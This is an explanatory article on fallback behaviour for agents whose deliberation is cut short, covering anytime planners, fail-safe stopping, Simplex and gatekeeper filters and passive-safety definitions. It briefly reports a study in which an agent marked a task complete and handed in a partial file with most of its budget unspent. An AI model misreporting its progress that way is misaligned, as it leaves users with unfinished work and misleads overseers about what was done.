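# Safe fallback behaviour when an AI agent's deliberation is cut short

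## What is a fallback, and what cuts an agent's deliberation short?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery robots, programs that sort medical scans by urgency and language models that book travel. Most agents deliberate before they act, by comparing plans, weighing evidence or writing out a chain of reasoning. Sometimes the time to act comes before they have reached an acceptable decision. A fallback is the behaviour an agent switches to when this happens, such as braking, following the last plan that passed a safety check, declining to answer or handing the case to a person. The event that starts the fallback is its trigger.

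Designers choose a fallback because they expect it to be safer than acting on an unfinished decision, but it may be safer for only some of the people involved. A car that stops in its lane spares its passengers a bad plan but becomes an obstacle for the drivers behind it.

### Why an agent cannot always finish

Choosing an action takes computation, and computation takes time. Russell and Subramanian therefore concluded in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that a perfectly rational agent, one that takes the best available action at every instant, cannot exist except in trivial environments. Their formal model also treats delay as an action. At each time step, the environment moves from its state X(t) to the next by a fixed rule, X(t+1) = f(A(t), X(t)), where A(t) is the agent's action. If the program is still computing, A(t) is a null action, and the state changes anyway. Their example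 is a chess program that would find the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long.

Russell and Subramanian point out that working out how long to think also takes an agent time, and is often harder than the original problem. They prefer to judge whole programs rather than single decisions, and call a program "bounded-optimal" if it behaves as well as its machine allows in the environment it faces. On this view, the fallback is part of the design, and someone has to choose it beforehand because the agent will have little time to invent one when it needs it.

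The older idea behind this is bounded rationality. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s to challenge economists' picture of a person who knows every option and computes the best one. Simon (2008), in *Rationality, bounded*, defined it as rational choice by someone with limited knowledge and computing capacity. One of his examples was chess, where calculating the best move exactly would mean examining more positions than there are molecules in the universe. His substitute for maximising was "satisficing", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes as going through the options until one reaches a preset level of "good enough". Satisficing provides a rule for when to stop looking, but it doesn't specify what an agent should do if time runs out before it finds a good-enough option, which is when it needs a fallback.

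How much delay costs depends on the situation. Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a paper that dates from 1987, imagined a computer in an intensive-care unit that must decide whether to give a costly treatment to a patient with fast-changing breathing symptoms. The longer it computes, the more precise its estimate of the patient's condition, and the more that estimate is worth medically; call this worth V₀(t). Meanwhile the patient is gasping. Horvitz therefore multiplies the worth by a discount D(t) that falls from one towards zero:

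V(t) = D(t) × V₀(t)

The product of V₀ and D rises, peaks and then falls. At the peak, another second of computing raises V₀ by the same percentage as the delay lowers D. After that, the answer keeps improving, but the delay reduces its value to the patient by more than the improvement adds.

If the patient's oxygen level worsens, D falls more steeply, and a quick, rough method becomes better than a slow, precise one. If blood pressure suddenly collapses, a stored rule may be better than both, even though further computing can't improve it. This is the argument for a default action, which designers fix in advance and the agent can always take without further computation. Horvitz's curves are illustrations and are not based on patient data.

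*Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026) tested a simulated robot that uses a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to interpret corridor signs and delivery requests. When the model answered immediately, the robot made a wrong decision in 25% of the sign missions and 37% of the deliveries. Full reasoning cut these rates to 1% and 2%. But full reasoning can take most of a minute on a robot's own computer, and pedestrians in the corridor keep walking during that time. The robot therefore follows its current plan until the last moment when it can still stop clear of the walls and everyone's predicted path, then brakes whether or not the model has answered.

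### What starts a fallback

Six kinds of event can act as triggers:

- A missed deadline. The agent reaches its limit with the work unfinished. The limit may be a number of seconds, of turns, or of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).
- No acceptable plan. The search ends in time, but every candidate fails the safety check.
- Low confidence. The agent has an answer, and its estimated reliability lies below a threshold.
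- Conditions outside the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which the makers designed the system to work.
- Component failure. A sensor, a brake, a computer or a data connection stops working properly.
- An unanswered request. The system asks a person to take over, and nobody responds.

These cases need different remedies, since more time fixes a missed deadline but may not help a search that has found no acceptable action. For the second case, *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out a sequence of responses: brake to a stop, reverse to the last position from which an acceptable action existed, search again among more candidates, and finally ask a human to steer. Braking is checked offline for every state in the robot's operating range, so it is always available under the paper's assumptions. The later steps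 are presumably meant to get the robot moving again. The paper also recommends that developers report how often a robot falls back as well as how often it collides, because a robot that is safe only through constant stopping is of little use.

Missed deadlines don't always show up in an agent's success rate. In one simulated navigation test in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026), the agent completed every task, yet 85.5% of its calls to the planner exceeded a limit of 2.5 seconds. Software agents more often have a limit on turns or tokens than on time, and reaching it can make them fail the task. *Aegis* (2025) allowed agents 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task, after checking that every task could be solved within those limits. Running out still accounted for 45% of failures in a retail workload and 83% in one built on customer records.

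An agent can also leave a job unfinished without any limit or trigger cutting its deliberation short. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which gave each agent 5 million tokens, 39 of 60 runs ended because the agent marked the task complete. One of these agents misjudged its progress and handed in a partial file of 49 answers with nearly 4.95 million tokens unspent. *BAGEN* (2026) tests a skill close to judging progress by asking agents partway through a task whether they can finish within the remaining budget and, if so, how many more tokens they will need.

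### Failures, domain exits and exhausted computation

The most detailed public definitions of fallback are for road vehicles, and engineers wrote them mostly to cover breakdowns. SAE International, the engineering body that sets the levels of driving automation, ties fallback to either a system failure that affects driving or an exit from the operational design domain. The CCAM Taxonomy's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, reproduces that wording from the 2021 edition of SAE's standard J3016. The International Organization for Standardization named the same two events in 2022, according to the CCAM Taxonomy's *Driving automation fallback* (2025). BSI (2023), the British standards body, has a longer list, which includes mechanical breakdown and a human driver who does not respond to a request to resume driving. None of these definitions includes a planner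 running out of time.

A timeout is a poor fit for the category of system failure. Standardland's *DDT performance-relevant system failure* defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents reliable driving "on a sustained basis" (DDT is the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving). A planner that misses one cycle but delivers a plan in the next does not meet that definition, though one that misses every cycle arguably does.

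The same fallback can still serve for both a broken sensor and a slow computation, because in either case the car is moving, has no acceptable plan for the next few seconds, and has to reach a state in which having no plan does less damage. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes a general scheme that does not depend on which of the two set it off. A supervisor watches for the trigger and then brings the car within a finite time to a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that the standards prescribe, while respecting safety limits on the way.

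The equipment still available and the chance of recovery depend on what triggered the fallback. In a passage of J3016 quoted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), SAE expects the way a car reaches the minimal risk condition to vary with the type and extent of the failure and with conditions at the time. After a timeout, the brakes, steering and sensors all still work, and the next planning attempt may succeed. Emam and Gerdts (2025), in *Safety-oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles*, simulated a car driving between two obstacles, with a cap on the planner's iterations to represent a time limit. One version of the car switched to a stopping plan whenever the main planner failed. It slowed down repeatedly, each slowdown made the planning problem easier, and the main planner then took over again and got the car through. The car could not have recovered this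 way with a broken brake.

### Four families of fallback

An agent can carry on with its last safe plan because planners usually plan further ahead than they act. Emam and Gerdts's planner, for example, plans 3.5 seconds ahead in steps of 0.14 seconds. Planners of this type normally carry out only the first step before planning again, so most of the old plan is still unused when a new one fails to arrive. The car can follow the rest if it is close to where the old plan assumed it would be and the path still clears the obstacles. This works for a few seconds at most. In the same obstacle test, the car with this fallback made both turns and then got stuck at the bottleneck. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) makes the method more dependable by accepting a new plan only if it includes a safe way out, so the car always has the previous way out to follow.

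Stopping is the usual default action for machines that move, but it does not guarantee safety. *Mosaic* (2026), a driving system that combines several planners, makes an emergency stop when every proposal has failed verification, and the stop itself does not have to pass. *AutoAgent0* (2026) brakes as a last resort, and this braking also lacks the assurance of a verified trajectory. Collisions can still happen after a machine has stopped. Iqbal's robot never hit anyone while it was moving, but in 23% of 63,000 simulated missions, pedestrians who never gave way walked into it once it had stopped.

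An agent that gives answers or decisions can abstain, which means giving none on a particular case, or refuse, which means declining a request because it is uncertain or because the act would be wrong. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) limits abstention to questions that a model cannot reliably resolve, whereas *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of language models, defines it as refusal to answer and includes refusals meant to prevent harm. The difference matters in practice because more evidence may resolve a doubtful case but will not make a harmful request acceptable.

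Deferral means passing the case to a human or another system to decide. The vocabulary overlaps here too, since *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) uses "epistemic deferral" for a model's reply that it cannot answer, even though nobody else receives the question. Deferral makes someone at least formally responsible for helping the person who asked, who would have to find help alone if the model only declined to answer.

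Returning the best answer so far belongs to none of these families. An anytime algorithm, which can return its current best result whenever something interrupts it, is still answering the original question, only less well. A fallback gives up on that question for the moment and does something else. The line matters because a half-finished answer can be worse than none, as the main planner of Emam and Gerdts illustrates. It begins with the bare road and brings in the obstacles by degrees, moving each boundary of the drivable area according to

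boundary = (1 − ζ) × road edge + ζ × edge adjusted for obstacles

as ζ goes from 0 to 1. If time runs out at ζ = 0.5, the path in hand may respect only half of an obstacle's width. Emam and Gerdts therefore let the car use the latest partial path only if it passes a separate safety check, and when it fails the car needs one of the true fallbacks.

### Who is affected

A fallback can affect five groups of people: the user or passenger who relies on the agent; the operator who runs it and is responsible for it; third parties close enough to feel its effects; people who need whatever the stalled agent is blocking, such as a traffic lane or a place in a queue; and the person who receives the case when the agent defers. Three invented cases show how differently a fallback can affect these groups, leaving aside how much harm it moves from one to another.

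Suppose a car's planner times out on a busy street and the car brakes to a halt in its lane. The passenger avoids an unchecked manoeuvre but is now in a stationary car among moving ones. The operator loses the trip and may have to send someone out. A cyclist close behind must brake hard or swerve into the next lane. An ambulance further back cannot get through. A remote assistant gets a question about a street he was not watching a moment ago.

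Suppose a hospital classifier that ranks chest X-rays by urgency has low confidence in its result for one scan and passes the scan to a radiologist. The patient avoids a machine's guess but waits longer. The hospital avoids an error it would have had to answer for, but pays for a reading it had hoped to do without. If the patient has tuberculosis, the rest of the household stays exposed until the radiologist reads the scan. Patients further down the radiologist's list move back a place. The radiologist gets a run of difficult scans with no easy ones in between.

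A software agent changing a flight booking runs out of its token budget after cancelling the old ticket but before buying the new one. Like the car, the agent has stopped, but its task is half done. The traveller has no seat and may not know it. The company that runs the agent has paid for the tokens and owes the traveller a remedy. The colleagues expecting the traveller lose their meeting. Another customer cannot buy the seat that the agent had put on hold. The support clerk has to find out which steps went through before she can fix the booking.

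## How does a planner keep a safe action ready while it is still computing?

Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988), a paper about agents whose time for deliberation varies between situations. Such an algorithm always has an answer ready, but a moving machine's best plan so far may lead into an obstacle. Many motion planners therefore accept a plan only if it ends in a manoeuvre that brings the machine to a safe state.

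### Deciding when to stop computing

An anytime algorithm's performance profile is a curve that shows the expected quality of its answer after a given amount of computing time. Designers obtain it by running the algorithm on many sample problems, recording the quality at set times and averaging the results. The curve usually rises steeply at first and then flattens.

The profile helps to decide when to stop. If Q(t) is the expected quality after time t and C(t) is the cost of having waited that long, in the same units, the best moment to stop is the one that maximises

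Q(t) − C(t)

Horvitz expressed this same trade-off with a discount for delay. Suppose a delivery van waits at the depot while a computer improves its route. After one minute of computing, the route takes 60 minutes to drive. After two minutes it takes 55, after three 53, and after four 52.5. The second minute of computing saves five minutes of driving and the third saves two. The fourth would save only half a minute of driving but delay the van by a full minute, so the van should leave after three.

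A performance profile is an average, so a particular run can do better or worse. Shlomo Zilberstein's survey *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996) therefore discusses monitoring, which lets a program revise its stopping time during the run if it can measure the quality of its current answer.

Zilberstein also distinguishes interruptible algorithms from contract algorithms, which must be given their time allowance at the start and may have nothing useful to return if interrupted sooner. A programmer can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly with doubling allowances, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and keeping the answer from the last finished run. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run ends. If that happens in the 8-second run, almost 15 seconds have passed and the latest answer available is from the 4-second run. The interruptible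 version can therefore take up to four times as long as the contract algorithm to produce the same answer.

### Why the best plan so far may be unsafe

Quality in a performance profile usually means something like route length or ride comfort. A plan can score well on these and still be dangerous to follow, because it covers only the next few seconds.

A car's two-second plan might end with the car travelling at 15 m/s, ten metres behind a parked lorry, with no room to swerve. The plan contains no collision, but a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 18.75 m to stop from that speed, so it will hit the lorry if the planner produces nothing more. Roboticists call the car's state at the end of this plan an inevitable collision state, meaning that it hasn't hit anything yet but no available action will prevent a collision.

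More computing time makes this less likely, since a planner that looks further ahead will detect the lorry sooner, but the interruption may still come first.

### Ending every plan with a stop

The remedy is to change what counts as a plan:

1. Each plan has a main part, in which the machine makes progress, followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre that brings it to a safe state. The safety check covers both.
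2. While the machine carries out the main part of its current plan, the planner works on the next one. The new plan starts from the position and speed that the machine will have at the deadline.
3. If a new plan passes the check in time, the machine switches to it at the deadline and never uses the old plan's fail-safe manoeuvre.
4. If no new plan passes in time, the machine carries on with the old plan. Only the fail-safe manoeuvre is left, so it comes to a stop.

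Holmes, Kousik and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design*, built the stop into the mathematics of a robot arm's movements. If a joint is turning at speed v₀ when a plan begins, its speed during the plan is

- v₀ + a × t until the planning deadline, and then
- a straight-line decrease to zero by the end of the plan.

The planner chooses only the acceleration a, and every plan it can propose ends with the joint at rest. Holmes and colleagues make the second phase long enough for every joint to stop from its top speed.

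The safe state can be in the air. *Safe, Aggressive Quadrotor Flight via Reachability-based Trajectory Design* (Kousik, Holmes and Vasudevan, 2019) uses a stationary hover for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, because the drone can land vertically from there. Each plan lasts three seconds, and the drone has 0.75 s to find the next one. It reaches its planned peak speed after one second, then slows to a hover over the remaining two.

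Another way to guarantee a stop is to leave braking out of the plan and reserve enough room for it. *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design* (Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called reachability-based trajectory design. Before the robot sets off, the method computes the forward reachable set of each possible plan, which is all the points that any part of the robot might occupy while following that plan, allowing for imperfect steering. While the robot is moving, the planner discards every plan whose reachable set touches an obstacle and picks the best of the rest. The robot must always be able to brake to a stop inside the reachable set of its current plan, which the planner has already checked is clear.

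One of their robots, a two-wheeled Segway, needs up to 0.625 m to stop from its top speed of 1.25 m/s, and it travels another 0.625 m during the half-second allowed for planning. A one-second plan at full speed is 1.25 m long, which is just enough for both. Braking takes about 1.5 s, so a plan that covered the full planning and braking time at that speed would be 2.5 m long, and the robot would have to keep twice as much space clear.

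### Why the machine stays safe from one plan to the next

The argument is by induction. The machine starts the first planning cycle with a plan whose remaining part, including the fail-safe manoeuvre, is free of collisions, and if this is true at the start of one cycle, it is also true at the start of the next.

If the machine sets off with a checked plan, it will have a collision-free plan at the start of every cycle. When the planner finds a new plan that passes the check, the machine follows that plan. When the planner finds nothing, the machine follows the rest of its old plan, which is free of collisions because the whole plan was. Once the machine has stopped, it can keep planning from where it is and leave when a plan passes the check.

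This argument does not depend on how fast or how good the planner is. Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues cut their planner off at the time limit instead of proving that it finishes on time. Their theorem guarantees that the robot can then either follow a new safe plan or brake safely.

The guarantee does depend on several things outside the planner:

- A safe start. The machine needs one checked plan before it moves, since the induction has nothing to build on otherwise.
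- Sound prediction. The check must cover every place that other people and vehicles could occupy while the plan runs. Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues satisfy this by allowing only obstacles that stand still.
- Correct sensing. The robot must detect every obstacle within its sensor range, and none may appear inside that range without first crossing its edge. The robot treats hidden areas as obstacles, and it enlarges each detected obstacle by the greatest possible error in its estimate of its own position.
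- Working brakes. The machine must slow down at least as quickly as the model predicts.
- An honest clock. The time allowed for planning has to include the time needed to process the sensor data.

The proof also counts a stationary machine as safe, which leaves out anyone who runs into it.

### A worked example at 15 m/s

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s², and its planner has 0.5 s per cycle. Braking to a stop takes 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5 s and 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 18.75 m. The car covers 7.5 m during the 0.5 s of planning.

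The current plan is to drive on for 0.5 s and then brake, so it needs this much clear road:

7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m

A new plan can begin only when the planning time is over, 7.5 m further on. It also consists of 0.5 s of driving followed by braking. Measured from where the car is now, it needs

7.5 + 7.5 + 18.75 = 33.75 m

Suppose a lorry is standing 30 m ahead. The current plan is safe because it stops the car at 26.25 m. A new plan at the same speed would stop the car at 33.75 m, so the check rejects it. The planner may find a slower plan that fits. If it hasn't found one after half a second, the car brakes and stops 3.75 m short of the lorry.

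For speed v, braking rate a and planning time t, the clear distance needed for a new plan is

2 × v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues use the same reasoning in a theorem that sets a minimum sensor range, and they add twice the possible error in the robot's position. Planning time counts twice because the car keeps moving while it computes a new plan, and again while it follows that plan and computes the next. At 15 m/s, each extra tenth of a second of planning time requires another 3 m of clear road. If the planner needed one second, the car would need 48.75 m. With that planner, a car that could see only 33.75 m ahead would have to slow to about 11.4 m/s, even if the planner never missed a deadline.

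The brakes matter just as much. Suppose a wet road halves the car's braking to 3 m/s² while the planner still assumes 6 m/s². An obstacle just beyond 26.25 m would pass the check, but the car would hit it at about 10.6 m/s because the induction, though correct, relied on a false assumption about braking.

### Trials from 2018 to 2020

The most informative early test of reachability-based trajectory design compared it with two other planners in a simulated passenger car. Vaskov, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model*, used CarSim, a commercial simulator that models the engine, chassis and tyres. They generated ten versions of a 1,036 m two-lane loop, each with seven bends and 20 stationary obstacles spaced 40 to 55 m apart. The car drove at up to 15 m/s and detected obstacles only within its sensor range. That range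 had to be at least 42.4 m, more than in the example above, partly because this car braked more gently. It needed 15.4 m to stop from 11 m/s, a deceleration of about 4 m/s².

The first comparison planner was a rapidly-exploring random tree, which strings together short random movements and keeps the ones that avoid obstacles. The second was GPOPS-II, a commercial optimiser that searches for the best path under a list of constraints. Vaskov and colleagues first gave all three planners 0.5 s to produce each plan, then reran the two comparison planners with more time.

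| Planner | Time per plan | Average share of track completed | Crashes | Safe stops before the finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability-based design | 0.5 s limit | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Random tree | 0.5 s limit | 13% | 1 | 9 |
| Random tree | 5 s | 31% | 0 | 10 |
| GPOPS-II | 0.5 s limit | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| GPOPS-II | 3.71 s on average | 100% | 0 | 0 |

With the half-second limit, GPOPS-II stopped safely in all ten runs but never completed a lap. Comparing crashes alone would rank it equal to the winner. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* recommends reporting fallbacks alongside collisions for cases like this. Given enough time, GPOPS-II finished every lap, but its longest computation took 72.58 s. At 15 m/s, a real car would travel more than the length of the track in that time.

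Like an anytime algorithm, the random tree completed more of the track when it had longer to compute. It crashed once, when it failed to find a working braking path. It searched for one in every cycle alongside its ordinary path, but it had to find both within the same half-second. The crash shows that a fallback can also miss the deadline if the machine has to compute it at the moment it is needed.

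Reachability-based design took 0.09 s per plan on average. Its longest computation lasted 0.50 s, so it probably reached the limit at least once and recovered, since it finished every lap. Much of its speed comes from doing the reachability calculations beforehand. The comparison was small, covering ten simulated tracks with no moving traffic. The inventors of the winning method ran it and also chose the settings for the other methods. Vaskov and colleagues left tests on a physical car and the effects of road friction to later work.

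Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues also ran the method on the Segway, which replanned every 0.5 s among boxes scattered around a room, and on a small car-like rover, which drove at 1.5 m/s on a mock road and replanned every 0.375 s. They report that the method remained safe across thousands of simulations and dozens of runs on the real robots. The quadrotor flew at up to 5 m/s through 500 simulated cluttered spaces without a crash. Holmes and colleagues had no collisions in simulation or on a real arm. None of the obstacles in the arm and ground-robot studies moved on its own.

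### Handing control to a simpler controller

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed a related design, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s to protect against undiscovered mistakes in complicated control programs. Sha explained the reasoning in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple, thoroughly verified controller stands by. A decision module repeatedly checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from its present state, and switches to it before that stops being true.

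Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose flight computers carried a sophisticated set of control laws for normal use and a secondary set based on those of the older 747.

The switch to the fallback has to come slightly early. The car in the worked example needs 18.75 m to stop. If its decision module checks the distance to a stationary obstacle every 0.1 s, the car moves 1.5 m between checks. The module must therefore start braking once the distance falls below 20.25 m, because by the next check the car would be too close to stop in time. Iqbal's robot applies the same kind of rule while it waits for its slow language model.

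Simplex lets engineers argue that a system is safe without relying on the complex controller, which may be late, wrong or frozen. They have to verify only the simple controller, the decision module and their model of the machine. The drawback is that the simple controller sometimes takes over in situations the complex one would have handled well.

Gatekeeper, a recent family of methods, reduces that drawback by looking for the latest safe moment to switch from the planner's route to a backup. It runs as a program between a robot's planner and the controller that drives its motors. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) describes its three kinds of trajectory. A backup trajectory leads to a set of states in which the robot can remain safely. A candidate trajectory follows the planner's route for a while and then changes to a backup.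 The committed trajectory is the one the robot follows. Among the candidates that pass the safety check, gatekeeper commits to the one that stays on the planner's route longest. If no candidate passes, the robot keeps following its previous committed trajectory.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a comparative review, describes the search, which starts with the longest switching time and works down towards zero until a candidate passes. An older method, model predictive shielding, uses the same candidates and check but fixes the switching time in advance.

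Suppose gatekeeper tries switching times in half-second steps for the car travelling at 15 m/s with an obstacle 60 m ahead. Driving on for 3 s and then braking would take 63.75 m, which fails. Driving on for 2.5 s and then braking would take 56.25 m, which passes. The car can commit to that trajectory and go 2.5 s without a new plan before it has to brake. A filter with a fixed switching time of 0.5 s would have established only that the next half-second was safe.

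A designer may not always want the robot to stay on the planner's route for as long as possible. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) lets the designer choose any cost function for the committed trajectory to minimise. As in the induction above, the robot is safe for all future time if it starts with a valid committed trajectory.

The backup can also complete the task instead of stopping the agent. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) considers a quadrotor with some unknown physical properties, such as its drag, that could fly more efficiently if it measured them. The method first computes a cautious backup trajectory all the way to the goal. The planner then proposes detours for measuring these properties, each of which has to rejoin the backup. The drone takes a detour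 only if it passes the safety check and keeps the whole mission within a cost limit. Otherwise it follows the backup and still completes the mission, though less efficiently.

The safety of this scheme depends on the drone observing its own state perfectly and on disturbances such as gusts staying below a known maximum. The equations describe a single machine, so to use them in traffic, a designer would have to include the possible movements of other road users in the definition of what is safe.

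### What planners assume about other road users

The check is much harder for a moving person than for a parked lorry, because the planner has to work out where the person might be at each moment of the plan. Two recent driving planners do this very differently.

Emam and Gerdts use one prediction for each road user. Their planner is a model-predictive controller, the name for planners that carry out only the first step of each plan before planning again. It receives the position and speed of every obstacle, and then projects them forward with a simple rule. Pedestrians keep the same velocity, while vehicles keep the same curvature and acceleration. When the controller times out, the car has three possible fallbacks:

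- the latest partial solution from the current cycle, if it passes a safety check
- the unused part of the previous cycle's solution
- a stopping trajectory, which a separate controller can compute at the same time as the main one

The induction helps to identify where these fall short. The previous solution need not end with the car at rest, so it can run out before a new plan arrives. The stopping trajectory does end at rest, but computing it means solving another optimisation problem, which also takes time. In the test with two stationary obstacles, this took 20 ms on average, against 14 to 45 ms for the different versions of the whole controller. These times are much shorter than the half-second limits of 2019, although the problems differ too much for a direct comparison. An average also doesn't guarantee that the stopping trajectory will be ready in time in the worst case.

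The partial-solution fallback did best in that test, taking the car past both obstacles with little braking. In a second test, the car had to overtake a vehicle moving at 4 m/s. All five versions of the controller succeeded, including one with no fallback, so the result is little evidence of which fallback works best around moving traffic. Emam and Gerdts ran both tests in simulation and have not yet tried the method on a real vehicle.

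The check can fail because it relies on a single prediction. Suppose a pedestrian is walking along the kerb at 1.4 m/s. The rule places her 4.9 m further along the pavement at the end of the controller's 3.5 s horizon. If she turns and steps into the road instead, she could be well inside the car's lane by then, and a trajectory that passed the check, even a stopping trajectory, could hit her.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* uses two forecasts. The car chooses its main plan assuming that visible road users will do what seems most likely and that nobody will emerge from a hidden area. But every plan must also include a safe way out that avoids every position other road users could reach, including road users the car cannot see. The car computes sets of these positions that are at least as large as the true ones, so the induction still holds when the first forecast is wrong.

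The test simulated a road over a crest, where the car's view shrank from 50 m to 15 m. The car could brake at up to 5 m/s², and its planner ran every 0.2 s. A car that starts braking after one cycle can therefore stop within 15 m only from speeds below about 11.3 m/s. The car arrived at 14 m/s, and its target speed was 15 m/s.

Three versions of the planner drove towards the crest, once with a clear road beyond it and once with a stationary car hidden there. The first version considered only visible traffic, so it kept its speed and could not stop in time for the hidden car. The second had a safety filter that checked for possible hidden cars but did not influence the main plan. It drove normally for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not a car was there. If the road was clear, it then accelerated sharply until the filter triggered again. The full method slowed gradually before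 the crest and could stop for the hidden car without an emergency intervention.

The planner protects only against the people and movements included in its predicted sets. It assumes that it correctly detects everything in its line of sight, and it uses traffic rules to limit where other road users might go. On the crest, it assumes that other vehicles could travel forwards at up to 20 m/s, stop, or brake harder than the car itself, but could not come towards it in its own lane. Including oncoming vehicles in that lane would leave the planner with no safe option at any speed. An oncoming car at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop even if it brakes at 8 m/s², so it could appear 15 m away and hit the planner's car even if that car had already stopped.

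## Who is left at risk when a planner's stop is proved safe?

A planner's safety proof still holds when an oncoming driver hits the stopped car. Roboticists have defined which collisions count as the machine's and which as other people's in several ways, and each definition leaves different people outside the guarantee.

### Why the guarantees stop short of "no collisions"

The most ambitious goal would be to keep a robot out of every inevitable collision state, a concept Fraichard and Asama developed in 2004, so that it always has some way to avoid a crash. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) explains why a robot in unfamiliar surroundings can't meet this goal. The robot would need a path that stays clear forever, but it doesn't know where other people will go. If it knows only their top speed,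 the area each of them might occupy grows every second. A cyclist 30 m away who can ride at 6 m/s could, after five seconds, be anywhere within 30 m of where they started, including where the robot is standing. Eventually the possible positions cover the whole map, and no path is guaranteed to stay clear.

Some earlier researchers avoided the problem by assuming that the robot could move several times as fast as anything around it, or that obstacles would always appear far enough away. Neither assumption holds for cars in traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car surrounded by other cars, which has nowhere to go if any of them steers into it. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) likewise concludes that even perfect sensing can't guarantee safety on public roads.

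*ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests driving models by inserting objects into a car's path. With a look-ahead time of half a second, no constant braking rate up to 8 m/s² could prevent the collision in 22% of samples in one test set and 28% in the other. Swerving might have avoided some of these collisions, so not all of these samples were necessarily inevitable collision states.

Bouraine and colleagues therefore settled for a weaker promise, on the principle "better guarantee less than guarantee nothing".

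### What the weaker guarantees promise

They guarantee passive safety, which means that if a collision happens, the robot will be at rest. Maček, Vasquez and colleagues introduced the term in *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (2009), while designing a planner for a self-driving car at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology. A passively safe robot has to avoid only the states from which it would hit something before it could brake to a stop.

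Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, worked out the distances this requires and checked the proofs with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each logical step. Take a robot moving at speed v with braking rate b, among people or vehicles whose top speed is V. Leaving out the delay between its decisions, the robot must keep a distance of more than

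v² ÷ (2 × b) + V × v ÷ b

The first term is its own stopping distance, and the second is how far someone could travel towards it while it brakes.

A passively safe robot may still stop directly in front of someone who has no time to avoid it. Mitsch and colleagues call this going "kamikaze". Passive friendly safety rules it out by requiring the robot to leave others enough room to react and stop as well. If they react within τ seconds and can brake at a rate of at least c, the extra distance is

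V × τ + V² ÷ (2 × c)

Passive safety requires 56.25 m for a car travelling at 15 m/s among vehicles that can also reach 15 m/s, if they all brake at 6 m/s². If the other vehicles react within one second, the friendly version adds 33.75 m, for a total of 90 m.

The proof of passive friendly safety covers everything the robot's controller might choose to do, but it shows only that the other party has at least one way to stop in time. If they don't brake, the robot still counts as safe and the blame falls on them. In Iqbal's simulations, the pedestrians who walked into the stationary robot never gave way, so even passive friendly safety would not have required the robot to prevent those collisions.

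Mitsch and colleagues also define passive orientation safety, which limits the robot's responsibility to the area its sensors cover. If its sensors face forwards and somebody drives into it from behind, that person is at fault. They recommend this definition for structured places such as roads with lanes, where others can easily tell where the robot is going and what it can see.

In *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments*, Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues (2019) extended reachability-based trajectory design to moving obstacles. Under their formal definition, a moving robot is not at fault as long as it touches no obstacle, and a stationary robot is never at fault. They point out that a robot could satisfy this by never moving. They also considered requiring the robot to leave others room to brake or swerve, but that would have required assumptions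 about how quickly and sensibly other people react.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They tried to turn the legal duty of care into formulas, in a model called responsibility-sensitive safety. The model sets a safe distance for each pair of vehicles and defines how each must respond when they get closer than that. Under these rules, a driver who fails to respond properly is responsible for the resulting crash.

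For one car following another, the required gap is

v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_r) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear driver's response time, and a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b_r, while the front car brakes at no more than b_f.

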